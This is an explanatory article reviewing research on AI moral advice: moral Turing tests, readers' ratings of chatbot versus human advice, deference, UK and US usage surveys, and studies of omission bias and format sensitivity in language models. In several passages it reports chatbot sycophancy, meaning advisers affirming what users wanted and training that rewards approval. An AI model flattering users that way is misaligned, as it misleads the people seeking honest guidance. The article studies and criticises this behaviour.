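# AI moral advice that passes for human, and the risk of deferring to it too readily

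## What is AI moral advice, and what does it mean to defer to it?

AI moral advice is a recommendation from an AI system about what someone ought to do or think on a question of right and wrong. It may or may not include reasons. The system is usually a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on a vast amount of text to generate more text. Psychologists and philosophers want to know whether readers can tell such advice from a person's and whether readers rely on it more than they should.

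Someone promises to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200, then finds that it would sell for $300 online. Should the seller keep the promise? Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used this dilemma in an experiment and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write a four-sentence case for each side. The case for selling online was that the extra $100 could go toward education or a newer device, and that the uncle would probably understand. The case for keeping the promise was that trust and integrity matter more than any gain in money.

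The seller might also ask a chatbot which website pays most for used laptops, but that would be a practical question. A moral question would be about what the seller owes the uncle. Ayad and Mitra (2026), in *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments*, single out one common kind of moral question, the request for a verdict on a quarrel ("who was wrong?"). Their example is a man who wore a dirty T-shirt to his nephew's birthday party and wants to know whether his sister-in-law was right to call it disrespectful. They generated 690 requests of this kind and put them to four models, all small or old by the standards of late 2026. No model refused any of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave an explicit verdict about 65% of the time, while GPT-4.1 Mini and two Llama models more often offered thoughts on the situation without a verdict, which can still steer the reader.

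### Three meanings of "indistinguishable"

Suppose the seller gets two replies about the laptop, one from a chatbot and one from a friend. Calling the replies indistinguishable could mean any of three things.

The two replies may be indistinguishable in *source*, meaning the seller can't tell which came from the machine. Researchers call the ability to tell source detection, and an AI passes a "moral Turing test" if judges cannot tell its moral answers from a person's. The replies may be indistinguishable in *quality*, meaning the seller finds them equally good. Researchers test this with a comparative moral Turing test, in which judges who don't know the source rate whose moral answers are better. Or the replies may be indistinguishable in *influence*, meaning both shift the seller's view of the promise by the same amount.

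A result about whether people can recognize AI advice, how highly they rate it, or whether they follow it doesn't establish the other two. One reader might recognize the chatbot's reply by its tidy paragraphs and still think its advice as good as a friend's. Another might be unable to tell which reply is the chatbot's and find both useless. A third might greatly prefer one reply and then do what they were going to do anyway.

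*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations but neither changes* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to that last case. The researchers entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some participants first discussed the decision in a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Everyone who chatted with the LLM correctly believed that it was one. They also rated its advice 0.89 standard deviations higher than other participants rated the human advisers', which is a large gap in this kind of research. Yet there was no detectable difference in the advisers' influence on donations. The average donation was £25.80 after a chat with the LLM, £28.30 after a chat with a person and £30.40 with no advice, and differences of that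 size could easily arise by chance.

The researchers had truthfully told participants whom they would be talking to, so the perfect score on source doesn't show that participants could identify it themselves. Yet only 64% of those who chatted with a person believed they had, despite being told so. The two advisers may also have had equal influence only because neither had much, since people who got no advice gave about as much as everyone else.

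### Deferring and being convinced

Say the seller reads the chatbot's reply and decides to keep the promise. There are two quite different ways to get there.

The seller might follow ChatGPT's recommendation because they think it is usually sensible about these things. That is deference, which means adopting a judgment because the adviser made it, not because one has weighed the reasons oneself. Alternatively, the reply might mention the trust between uncle and seller, which the seller had overlooked, and on reflection that trust might seem worth more than $100. In that case it hardly matters who the adviser was, since the same point would have been just as persuasive from an anonymous source.

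Landes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a physicist and a bicycle. When a prominent physicist teaches that matter has more than four phases, most listeners believe it because the physicist seems to know and they couldn't check the claim themselves. A friend who calls your choice of bike terrible doesn't have that authority. But if the friend points out that you only plan to ride five flat, paved miles to work, and that a downhill mountain bike would be slow and uncomfortable on that road, you can see for yourself that you chose the wrong bike.

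In practice the two mix. You might drop the mountain bike partly because the point about the road was good and partly because you trust this friend's judgment. Philosophers call this partial deference, though some would reserve "deference" for cases in which the adviser's word overrides everything else a person has to go on. Landes and colleagues count it as deference whenever the adviser's word carries considerable weight as evidence.

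Deference can be reasonable, since nobody can verify most of what they know about physics or medicine. It is unwarranted when it gives an adviser more weight than the adviser's reliability, or the nature of the question, justifies. The nature of the question matters because many philosophers see something wrong with settling a moral question on another's word alone, even when the adviser is good.

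### Measuring the pull of advice

To put a number on influence, researchers can ask for a judgment, give the advice, and ask again. The weight that a person gave to the advice is then the distance they moved, as a share of the distance to the adviser's position:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final judgment} - \text{initial judgment}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial judgment}}$$

In the lottery example, suppose a participant leans toward giving £20, an adviser suggests £36 (about the average suggestion from both kinds of adviser in that experiment), and the participant settles on £28. The weight is (28 − 20) / (36 − 20) = 8/16 = 0.5, because the participant moved halfway toward the advice. Someone who ignores the advice scores 0, someone who adopts it fully scores 1, and someone who moves away from it gets a negative score.

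The measure works only when the adviser names a figure, and many don't. In the lottery study, the LLM suggested an amount in 64% of conversations, and human advisers did so in only a third. Advice about the laptop supports a side, not a point on a scale. So in one of their experiments, Landes and colleagues had participants mark their view on a slider from the selfish option to the generous one, before and after the advice, and analysed how far that view moved.

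A worse problem arises when the adviser agrees with the person from the start, because the denominator is then zero and the formula gives no usable answer. Chatbots often agree because they are prone to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Maier and colleagues found that 87% of their LLM advisers affirmed what the participant was doing, against 47% of the human ones. A participant who planned to keep all the money but had a few doubts may well have kept it because the adviser said that was perfectly reasonable. A before-and-after score would miss this effect, which could be detected only by a comparison with similar people who got different advice or none.

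The number also doesn't separate deference from persuasion. A seller who moves halfway because they trust ChatGPT and one who moves halfway after thinking hard about the uncle both score 0.5. Whether 0.5 is the right amount depends on how good the adviser is. Moving halfway looks fair if the adviser and seller are equally reliable, but it is too far if the adviser is less reliable. Matching the weight of advice to the adviser's reliability is called calibration, and it's hard to assess for moral questions because people disagree about what counts as a right answer.

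### How many people ask

Pollsters mostly ask about personal advice and emotional support. Both overlap with moral advice, but neither is the same thing.

The newest British figures come from a poll of 2,000 adults by the research firm Opinium for the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, released on 22 October 2026. Christian Daily International's *AI beats family, friends for personal advice among many users* gives the main results, including that 54% of those who use AI for personal advice found it more helpful than friends and family. Ipsos published an earlier poll in *Public opinion towards AI* (2025). The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) surveyed emotional uses of AI for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Of these surveys, Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, came closest to asking about morality.

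| Survey | Who answered | Use reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinium, via Christian Daily International | 2,000 British adults | AI chatbots for guidance on personal or relationship matters | 21% (42% of Generation Z) |
| Ipsos | 2,189 online British adults aged 16–75, July 2025 | "Ever used AI tools for" advice about personal problems or issues | 18% |
| AISI | 2,028 UK participants, census-representative | Emotional purposes, in the last year | 33% (8% weekly) |
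| Enock and Margetts | Weekly chatbot users among 2,002 UK adults, December 2025 | "Personal and emotional support", such as relationship problems or help with important decisions | 31% |
| Enock and Margetts | The same weekly users | "Deep and meaningful conversations", such as thoughts about religion and morality, or politics or music | 25% |

The two polls used different questions, so the difference between 18% and 21% is not evidence of growth. The last two rows describe weekly users, not the public. Weekly users made up about 68% of the sample, so 31% of them is about 21% of everyone who took part. That is probably still too high for the country as a whole, because Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, an online panel, and 93% of their respondents had tried an LLM, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC that they cite.

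The wording of survey questions also makes a big difference to the results. In February 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults and found that one in ten used chatbots for emotional support. A poll by Elon University and The Washington Post, covered by Newsday, found that 27% of Americans bring "personal, emotional or social queries" to chatbots, but this broader group includes people looking for entertainment. When the price-comparison company Uswitch asked UK adults about advice on "something personal", most often health, money or career, the figure was 43%, according to Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). Uswitch's figure comes from commercial research and deserves less weight.

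About a fifth of British adults seem to take personal problems to a chatbot, but how many take moral ones is unknown. The 25% who hold deep conversations include people who talk about music, and discussing religion isn't the same as asking what to do. The laptop seller is asking a moral question, but might report it as "help with important decisions" or might not think a $100 dilemma belongs in any of these categories.

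### Why it might matter

People can ask for advice without following it. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve*, ran a randomised trial with 2,302 UK residents, most of whom spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o. Two to three weeks later, 76% of this group said they had followed its advice, as did 60% of the control group, who had only chatted with it about hobbies and interests. The gap of 16 percentage points is a better guide than the 76% to what the advice sessions added. None of the sessions was specifically about right and wrong.

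There is less evidence on whether people check AI answers. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of Americans had, in the past week, acted on an AI answer on any subject without checking it. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) report that 39% of the US LLM users they surveyed felt they were growing too dependent on LLMs for answers instead of thinking for themselves.

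The worry about moral advice combines these observations. Chatbots give moral advice that readers mistake for a person's, or prefer to a person's, so nothing in the text makes them wary and they follow it without checking. Moral advice is also unusually hard to check. People can see when a weather forecast was wrong, but a seller who breaks a promise on bad advice may never find out that the advice was bad. The advice also has flaws. It may flatter the person asking, favour one moral outlook over others, or be much the same for everybody. A friend with poor judgment misleads only a few people, and other people's friends make different mistakes, so some of the damage cancels out. But a few models advise many millions of people, so the same error reaches all of them at once, including the friends who might have caught it.

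## Can people tell AI moral advice from human advice?

People can sometimes tell, but not reliably. In three sets of experiments, researchers told participants that a machine had written some of the moral passages and asked which ones. Participants were right between 49% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The machine-written passages all came from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now old models.

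### The moral Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge puts written questions to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed a moral version in 2000 to get around disagreement about which ethical standards a machine should meet. In its simplest form, the conversation is restricted to morality, and the machine counts as a moral agent if judges can't identify it more often than chance.

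They noted that someone can talk well about morality and behave badly, so in a second version the judges read descriptions of what a person and a machine each did, with identifying details removed. But a machine might then stand out because it consistently behaved better than the person, and it would be odd to fail it for that. So in the comparative version the judges pick the less moral of the two, and the machine passes if they don't pick it.

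Arnold and Scheutz objected in 2016 that any such test rests on imitation. A machine could pass by deceiving the judge, or by reasoning badly and happening to sound right. It could also pass while behaving worse than it was capable of. They wanted designers to verify systems instead, by building them so that people can inspect their reasoning and use it to predict their actions. In *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* (2023), Thomas and Hussain add that a person may be very good at saying that helping others is right, yet never help anyone. They think the second version has the same flaw, since its judges see only descriptions of actions. Philosophers still disagree about the test. Bohn defended it in *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), Diane Proudfoot replied the same year, and Bohn answered in 2025.

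The complaint about conduct matters less for advice, since someone wondering whether to break a promise to an uncle doesn't need an adviser that keeps its own promises. The complaint about imitation matters more, because an answer can sound like careful moral thinking when the system behind it is unreliable. There is some evidence of this in LLMs. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) reports an analysis of 13 models that used a scale of stages of moral reasoning. Some models justified low-stage choices with high-stage reasons, and all of them reasoned in nearly the same way about six very different dilemmas, which people don't do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists other failures, such as models that miss violations of human values or express different values when someone rewords the question. A model with these faults could still pass a moral Turing test, because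 a judge can't see them in a single answer.

### The first test of a large language model

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to run either test systematically (*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 2024). They asked 68 undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why each of ten acts was or wasn't wrong. Five were moral transgressions, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Trained raters then chose the best student answer for each act.

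GPT-4 answered the same questions. Its answers were at first much longer than the students', so the researchers set a limit of 600 characters. They used its first reply to each question. They also corrected the grammar in both sets and cut phrases like "In my opinion", which had opened almost every GPT-4 answer. The styles still differed. On the robbery, the student wrote that the man had robbed "a hard-working person of their money just to feed his addiction", while GPT-4 wrote about the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy".

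A sample of 286 US adults, similar to the population in age, gender and ethnicity, read all ten pairs. Without mentioning AI at first, the researchers asked which answer in each pair was better on ten qualities, or whether the two were equally good. Participants found GPT-4's answers more intelligent, rational, trustworthy, virtuous and fair, and agreed with them more. There was no clear difference in compassion, emotion or bias. The preference was strongest for intelligence, where the typical participant chose GPT-4's answer in three more pairs than the student's. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test, at least against undergraduates.

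Then the researchers revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it. On average, participants were right 71% of the time across the ten pairs, ranging from 58% for a pair about setting a fire to 82% for a pair about trying on a shirt in a store. Four in five participants were right more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore failed the ordinary moral Turing test, which Aharoni and colleagues had predicted it would pass.

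None of these passages was advice. Each explained why a stranger's act was or wasn't wrong, and participants couldn't ask a follow-up question.

### Did GPT-4 seem too good?

An AI can fail a Turing test by answering better than a person would, since the judge only has to notice a difference. A judge who knows that one of two passages came from a machine, and who expects a machine to be more articulate than a student, would correctly pick the better passage. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that participants in their study may have identified the AI this way.

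The researchers also asked participants how the two kinds of passage had differed. The most common choices were word choice and length (70% each), followed by how emotional the passage was (58%) and how rational (48%). Grammar was chosen by 37%, although the researchers had corrected it in both kinds of passage. In their own words, 68% of participants remarked at least once that a computer passage seemed more rational or less emotional. But participants gave these reasons after learning that a machine was involved, and people often explain a guess with reasons that played no part in it. The passages did differ slightly in length, with GPT-4's averaging 405 characters and the students' 324.

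One detail counts against the "too good" explanation. GPT-4's lead in the quality ratings was larger for moral transgressions than for broken conventions. If quality was the clue, participants should have found GPT-4 easier to spot on the moral transgressions, but they did slightly worse, with 70% correct against 73% for conventions.

An earlier experiment is even harder to reconcile with the idea that readers assume the better answer came from the machine. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists*, Howe, Fay and colleagues (2023) took 50 random questions from ten advice columns, including Dear Prudence and Miss Manners, and had GPT-4 answer them too. The questions were about social dilemmas, not all of them moral. Each of 404 readers saw one question with both answers. They judged ChatGPT's answer more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful,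 and better overall. When told that a computer had written one of the two, only 54% identified which, no better than chance. Readers who assumed the better answer was the machine's would usually have been right, so most can't have been assuming that.

Carelessness or a small sample probably doesn't explain the result at chance. The same readers had clear preferences on every question about quality. The sample was large enough to put the margin of error at about five percentage points, so a true figure near 70% is very unlikely. A second survey, with 401 people and shorter answers from ChatGPT, gave 49%.

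### Making AI text look human

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, altered the AI's text to test more directly which cues readers rely on. They began with 60 scenarios. Some were trivial, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop a runaway boxcar from hitting five people. Thirty people answered yes or no to each scenario and gave a reason. Two of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models did the same, in 30 runs each.

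Another 230 people then judged about 46 of these responses each, one at a time. They knew that some came from an AI (about half did) and earned a 5-cent bonus for every correct identification. With the older model, text-davinci-002, they were right 64% of the time. With the newer, more advanced one, text-davinci-003, they were right 71% of the time, and they did better on moral scenarios than on trivial ones. Garcia and colleagues describe the newer model's answers as more pedantic and repetitive. Both models tended to repeat the wording of the question ("it is not appropriate to…").

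The human answers were shorter, had more typos and used "I" more often, and participants relied on all three signs. So the researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite the older model's answers. The prompt asked for simple language, fewer than 120 characters and an occasional spelling mistake, and included three real human answers to imitate. Accuracy fell below 60% but stayed above chance. Participants still treated typos as a sign of a human writer, although typos were now about as common in the AI's answers. They also took words like "save" and "sacrificing" as signs of a machine. Neither model had been more willing than the human writers to sacrifice one person for several, although many people expect an AI to decide by counting lives.

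Participants also said whether they agreed with each response, and they agreed less with those they *believed* were AI-written, regardless of who wrote them. Yet in the dilemmas that involved harming someone personally, they agreed more with the newer model's answers than with the human ones. They seem to have liked some of the AI's answers but thought people wrote them. Garcia and colleagues call the effect of belief an anti-AI bias, and it may be one, but they didn't assign beliefs at random. Some participants may have decided that a machine wrote an answer because they found it cold or wrong.

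### Why the results differ

| Study | Human writers | AI text | Each reader judged | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharoni and colleagues | Philosophy undergraduates (best answers) | GPT-4, with a length limit | 10 pairs | 71% |
| Howe and colleagues, first survey | Advice columnists | GPT-4, plain prompt | 1 pair | 54% |
| Howe and colleagues, second survey | Advice columnists | GPT-4, limited to the columnist's length | 1 pair | 49% |
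| Garcia and colleagues | Online participants | Older GPT-3.5 model | 46 single texts | 64% |
| Garcia and colleagues | Online participants | Newer GPT-3.5 model | 45 single texts | 71% |
| Garcia and colleagues | Online participants | Older model, rewritten to look human | 46 single texts | Below 60% |

Length alone isn't enough to tell AI advice from human advice, even though chatbots tend to write more than people do. In the first survey by Howe and colleagues, ChatGPT's answers averaged 281 words and the columnists' averaged 142, but readers still couldn't tell which was which. Length may help when other signs support the same conclusion.

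Prompting is another possible explanation. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, suggest that participants in the undergraduate experiment could spot GPT-4 because nobody had told it to mimic an expert. But this can't fully explain the result, because Howe and colleagues hadn't told it to either and had only asked it to respond to the question.

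The human writers probably matter more. Columnists write for publication, in tidy paragraphs like a chatbot's, while undergraduates and online participants write a few quick sentences. If readers are relying on differences in style, researchers can remove those differences by choosing people who write like a chatbot or by telling the chatbot to write like ordinary people. The rewritten answers in the Garcia experiment are the best evidence for this, though the rewrite changed length, spelling and phrasing at once, so we can't tell which mattered most.

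Practice may also help readers spot AI answers. Someone who has read 20 answers that open by repeating the question may notice the pattern, which isn't possible with a single pair. None of the three studies varied the human writers or the number of texts while keeping everything else the same, so they don't show how much each contributed.

The percentages aren't quite comparable either. Picking the machine out of a pair is easier than judging one text alone, because the reader can compare. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for this kind of task, gives a rough conversion for readers who have no leaning toward either answer:

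$$p_{\text{single}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{pair}})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If $p_{\text{pair}}$ is 0.71, then $p_{\text{single}}$ is about 0.65. By this estimate, GPT-4 was about as hard to tell from philosophy students as the older GPT-3.5 was from online participants.

Some press coverage adds to the confusion by treating advice that people rate similarly as advice they can't tell apart. Meincke and colleagues asked people how useful they found advice from GPT-4 and from The New York Times's ethics columnist, and which they preferred, but not who had written it. Yet Knowledge at Wharton's *Would You Trust AI for Ethical Advice?* (2026) reports that participants "could not tell the difference" between the responses, and one website reposted the article under a headline saying that people "struggle to distinguish" them. Similar usefulness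 ratings don't show that participants struggled to tell the responses apart, though they might well have, since the researchers had given GPT-4 a sample of the columnist's writing to imitate.

### Newer models and readers without a warning

GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and both GPT-3.5 models are older. Garcia and colleagues published in August 2026 but collected their data between February and May 2024, and they warn that detection needs retesting with newer systems. It's hard to say whether newer models would be easier or harder to detect. They may have a more recognizable default style, as the newer of the two GPT-3.5 models did, but they are also better at following an instruction to write like someone else.

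Readers have also changed since the undergraduate experiment, whose participants rarely used chatbots. Aharoni and colleagues found no link between participants' recent chatbot use and their accuracy, but that is weak evidence about people who now read chatbot prose every day and may know its typical features well.

Live conversation might make detection easier, because the judge can ask awkward questions. Aharoni and colleagues note that their participants did about as well as people in an earlier, much larger Turing-style test with chatbots, which wasn't about morality. More recently, Brookings' *Do AI systems have moral status?* mentions researchers' announcement that an LLM had passed the Turing test, which also covers general conversation. People can also make the opposite mistake, as in the lottery experiment, where many doubted that their human adviser was human.

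All the accuracy figures in the table come from people who knew that a machine had written some of the text. Readers outside a laboratory often get no such warning, and being able to spot AI text when asked does little to protect them if they never consider the possibility. In the undergraduate experiment, participants had to say who they thought had written the answers before the researchers told them that a computer was involved. They could choose one of three kinds of student or "some other source", which they could specify. Only 7 of the 286 named AI. More people would probably think of it now, but that is still very few for a group that went on to score 71%.

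People who type a dilemma into ChatGPT know that an AI is answering. Those who could mistake AI advice for human advice are people who post the dilemma on a forum, read an advice column, or get a thoughtful message that a friend pasted from a chatbot.

### What a reader's guess is worth

If you read advice on a forum and decide that a person wrote it, your chance of being wrong depends on how well you can tell AI advice from human advice and on how much of the forum's advice comes from AI.

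Suppose you identify the source of advice correctly 70% of the time, whether the writer is a person or an AI. If half of all advice is AI-written, then out of 100 pieces you mistake 15 of the 50 AI-written ones for human and correctly recognize 35 of the 50 human ones. So of the 50 pieces you judge to be human, 15, or 30%, are AI-written.

Now suppose that nine tenths of the advice is AI-written. You mistake 27 of the 90 AI pieces for human and correctly recognize 7 of the 10 human ones. Of the 34 pieces that you judge to be human, 27 are AI, which is 79%. You are exactly as perceptive as before, but your verdict of "human" is now usually wrong. In general, if a share $p$ of all advice comes from AI,

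$$P(\text{AI} \mid \text{judged human}) = \frac{0.3\,p}{0.3\,p + 0.7\,(1-p)}$$

By the same arithmetic, if AI advice is rare, a moderator who deletes every post that looks like AI would mostly delete human writing. If a tenth of a forum's posts come from AI and the moderator correctly identifies 70% of each kind, then out of every 100 posts the moderator will flag 7 from AI and 27 from people.

These calculations assume that readers judge the same way whatever the mix of AI and human advice. Readers who know the mix can do better. On the forum where nine tenths of the advice comes from AI, a reader who called every piece AI without looking at it would be right 90% of the time, compared with 70% for one who read each piece carefully and judged it by its style.

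## Is the advice as good as readers think it is?

Readers often rate AI moral advice above advice from people, even professional ethicists, but those ratings are weak evidence that the advice is good. When researchers test models' moral judgments directly, the models mostly agree with people on clear cases and can list most of the considerations that philosophers do. On hard cases, many models change their recommendation when someone rewords the question. Most of the models tested are now old, so current ones may do better.

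### What readers' ratings measure

In a 2025 study, Danica Dillion, Debanjan Mondal, Niket Tandon and Kurt Gray compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes The New York Times's Ethicist column. They had 900 people rate advice on 50 dilemmas. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, participants found GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's, and about equally nuanced. In a companion study, 501 US adults rated moral explanations from the older GPT-3.5-turbo slightly above those of other participants.

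The researchers hadn't told the raters that some of the advice came from an AI, which reduced the scope for prejudice against machines. But the style of the advice could still have influenced them. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which may explain part of its lead. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025) goes further and attributes GPT-4's higher ratings in the comparison with philosophy undergraduates to style. In that experiment, Aharoni and colleagues had removed some but not all of the differences in style.

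Style has some value in advice. A kind tone may help someone who is upset about a family quarrel. But it doesn't make the recommendation right, and a blind rating combines tone and soundness in one judgment.

Ratings also depend on how much of the moral analysis is already in the question. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) took 12 dilemmas from earlier research and collected answers from six models and members of the public. 590 people compared the answers in pairs on five skills, such as spotting the morally relevant facts and weighing them. No model did worse than the public on any skill, and GPT-4o did better on four.

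For a second experiment, the researchers prepared 12 new scenarios. They removed morally loaded language and hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, as real life tends to do. This time Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did worse than the public at spotting what mattered. The gaps were modest. The researchers gave each adviser a score, β, relative to the public, and the chance that its answer beats the public's is

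$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta}}$$

GPT-4o scored 0.33 for spotting relevant facts in the first experiment, which means it would win 58% of the time. Claude scored −0.35 in the second, which implies a win rate of 41%.

The second experiment also included professional moral philosophers, and readers didn't rate their answers above the public's on any skill. Perhaps philosophers are no better than anyone else at everyday dilemmas, especially when compared with the best public answers, which the researchers had picked from several for each dilemma. Or perhaps untrained readers can't tell when a philosopher has reasoned better. If so, their preference for GPT-4o over Appiah is weak evidence of who gave the better advice.

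### Why nobody can simply mark the answers

An accountant can check a chatbot's tax advice, but contested moral questions have no agreed answers to check against, and experts can't easily supply them. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's rulings on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Because medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and even whole ethical frameworks, a program that copied one of them perfectly would still seem wrong to another.

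Some moral answers are still better than others. Almost everyone agrees that you should help the victim of a hit-and-run, and some advice is faulty on nearly any moral view because it contradicts itself, overlooks an important fact or depends on something irrelevant. Researchers therefore check whether a model agrees with most people, answers consistently and gives good reasons. They also ask experts to judge the advice, though the choice of experts affects the result.

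Agreement with the majority is the easiest of these to measure, but the majority can be wrong. Kilov and colleagues compare judging moral advice this way to testing a system's mathematics by how well it predicts people's answers. To get a perfect score, the system would have to reproduce common mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger.

### How far models agree with people

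An AI's moral ratings can correlate highly with people's and still differ from them, because a correlation mainly shows whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study in which two OpenAI models and 940 people rated 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with the human averages but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

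Models also agree with people least on the questions where people are most likely to want advice. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' judgments with people's on real-life dilemmas and found that the two agreed where there was a human consensus. Where people were divided, the models failed to reflect the range of views and relied on a narrower set of values.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked nine models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney, and found a similar pattern. When one patient was the better candidate in every respect, the models agreed with the near-unanimous human choice. They also usually agreed with people when the patients differed only in age or drinking habits, favoring the younger patient or the lighter drinker.

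People and models differed when they had to weigh one consideration against another. People generally cared more about age than about drinking, but sometimes passed over a younger patient who drank heavily and had a history of cancer. Both DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless. Several other models put drinking first. In the cases that divided people most, models gave more weight to the years of life a transplant would add, while people gave more weight to time on the waiting list.

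None of this shows that the models were wrong. Someone who thinks kidneys should go where they will add the most years of life would side with the models. But a patient's family might want to know that the adviser ranked the considerations in an order most people reject.

More worryingly, the models rarely expressed doubt. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across nearly all the scenarios, while most models hardly ever did. Changing the option to "I need more information" made little difference. The researchers then trained four open models on 3,960 human decisions. This improved the models' predictions of people's choices by up to about 20 percentage points, and the models began to choose the coin. But more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the human participant had made a choice.

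### Asking the same question in different words

Researchers can test whether advice is consistent without knowing the right answer. If two versions of a question describe the same choice but get contradictory recommendations, at least one recommendation is wrong.

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 for contradictions of this kind. The study began by comparing the models with 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas, on subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, which means they were more inclined to favor doing nothing, even when acting would help more people.

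A second experiment with reworded dilemmas showed that the models also leaned toward answering "no". If the laptop seller asked such a model, "Should I keep my promise?", it might answer "no", and it might also answer "no" to "Should I break my promise?" The human participants didn't show this bias, and neither did GPT-4o in *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, an earlier version of the paper. A third experiment used everyday quarrels from Reddit and again found both biases in the models and neither in people.

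The last experiment may explain where the biases come from. A version of Llama 3.1 without chatbot training had neither bias, while the version Meta had trained as a chatbot had both. Developers often train chatbots on people's ratings of their replies, but Maier told Dolan that such ratings aren't enough to detect or prevent these biases. Chatbots are trained partly to win approval, which is another reason to be wary of the high ratings readers give AI advice. The same training may also encourage sycophancy.

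*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested for omission bias in a newer set of models. One of its 218 scenarios involves a badly injured deer. In the first version, a friend will put the deer down only if you say so. In the second, the friend will do it unless you stop them. A model in favor of ending the deer's suffering should say yes to telling the friend to go ahead and no to stopping them. A model that says no both times lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second, so its answers don't reflect a view about whether the deer should be put down.

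| Model | Inaction both times | Action both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen 3.5, 27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

The figures after the model names are sizes in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In every family, the larger model was more consistent. Two of the small models favored the same outcome less than half the time, which is worse than they would have done by flipping a coin.

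These percentages overstate how often the problem would come up, because the researchers selected scenarios likely to provoke it. In a random sample from the same pool, models chose inaction both times in about 17% of cases on average, compared with 30% in the selected set. The test also can't separate a preference for inaction from a habit of saying no, since "no" means inaction in both versions. Prompting the models to consider moral principles before answering reduced the bias, though models sometimes moved toward choosing action both times.

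Even changing a question's format without changing its meaning can reverse a model's answer. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) used dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and it must kill one group or another. They presented each dilemma in 16 formats, for example by labelling the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", or by swapping their order. Llama 3.1 70B, the most consistent of the four models in this part of the study, gave the same answer in all 16 formats for only 12.6% of the dilemmas. Random answers would match all 16 times in about 0.003% of cases, so the model wasn't just guessing, but its answers to most of the dilemmas depended at least partly on the format.

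Some of those reversals are less damning than they look. Llama 3.1 70B was fairly consistent in choosing to save people over pets, but much less consistent when the two groups differed only in gender. In the gender cases, its answers disagreed across three formats about 70% of the time, close to the 75% expected from random choice. But many people think gender shouldn't matter in such a choice, and if a model has no preference and must still reply in one word, its answers will vary. Oh and Demberg considered "I cannot choose" a good response in principle, but had to exclude such replies from their calculations.

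Irrelevant information can also affect a model's moral verdict. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short stories about pleasant things, such as a picnic, or unpleasant things, such as a foul smell, before moral questions. Unpleasant stories made a small Llama model more than 30 percentage points less likely to choose the moral option in clear-cut cases. The effect was much weaker in GPT-4.1, the only large model they tested, and they detected no effect when it judged other people's behavior.

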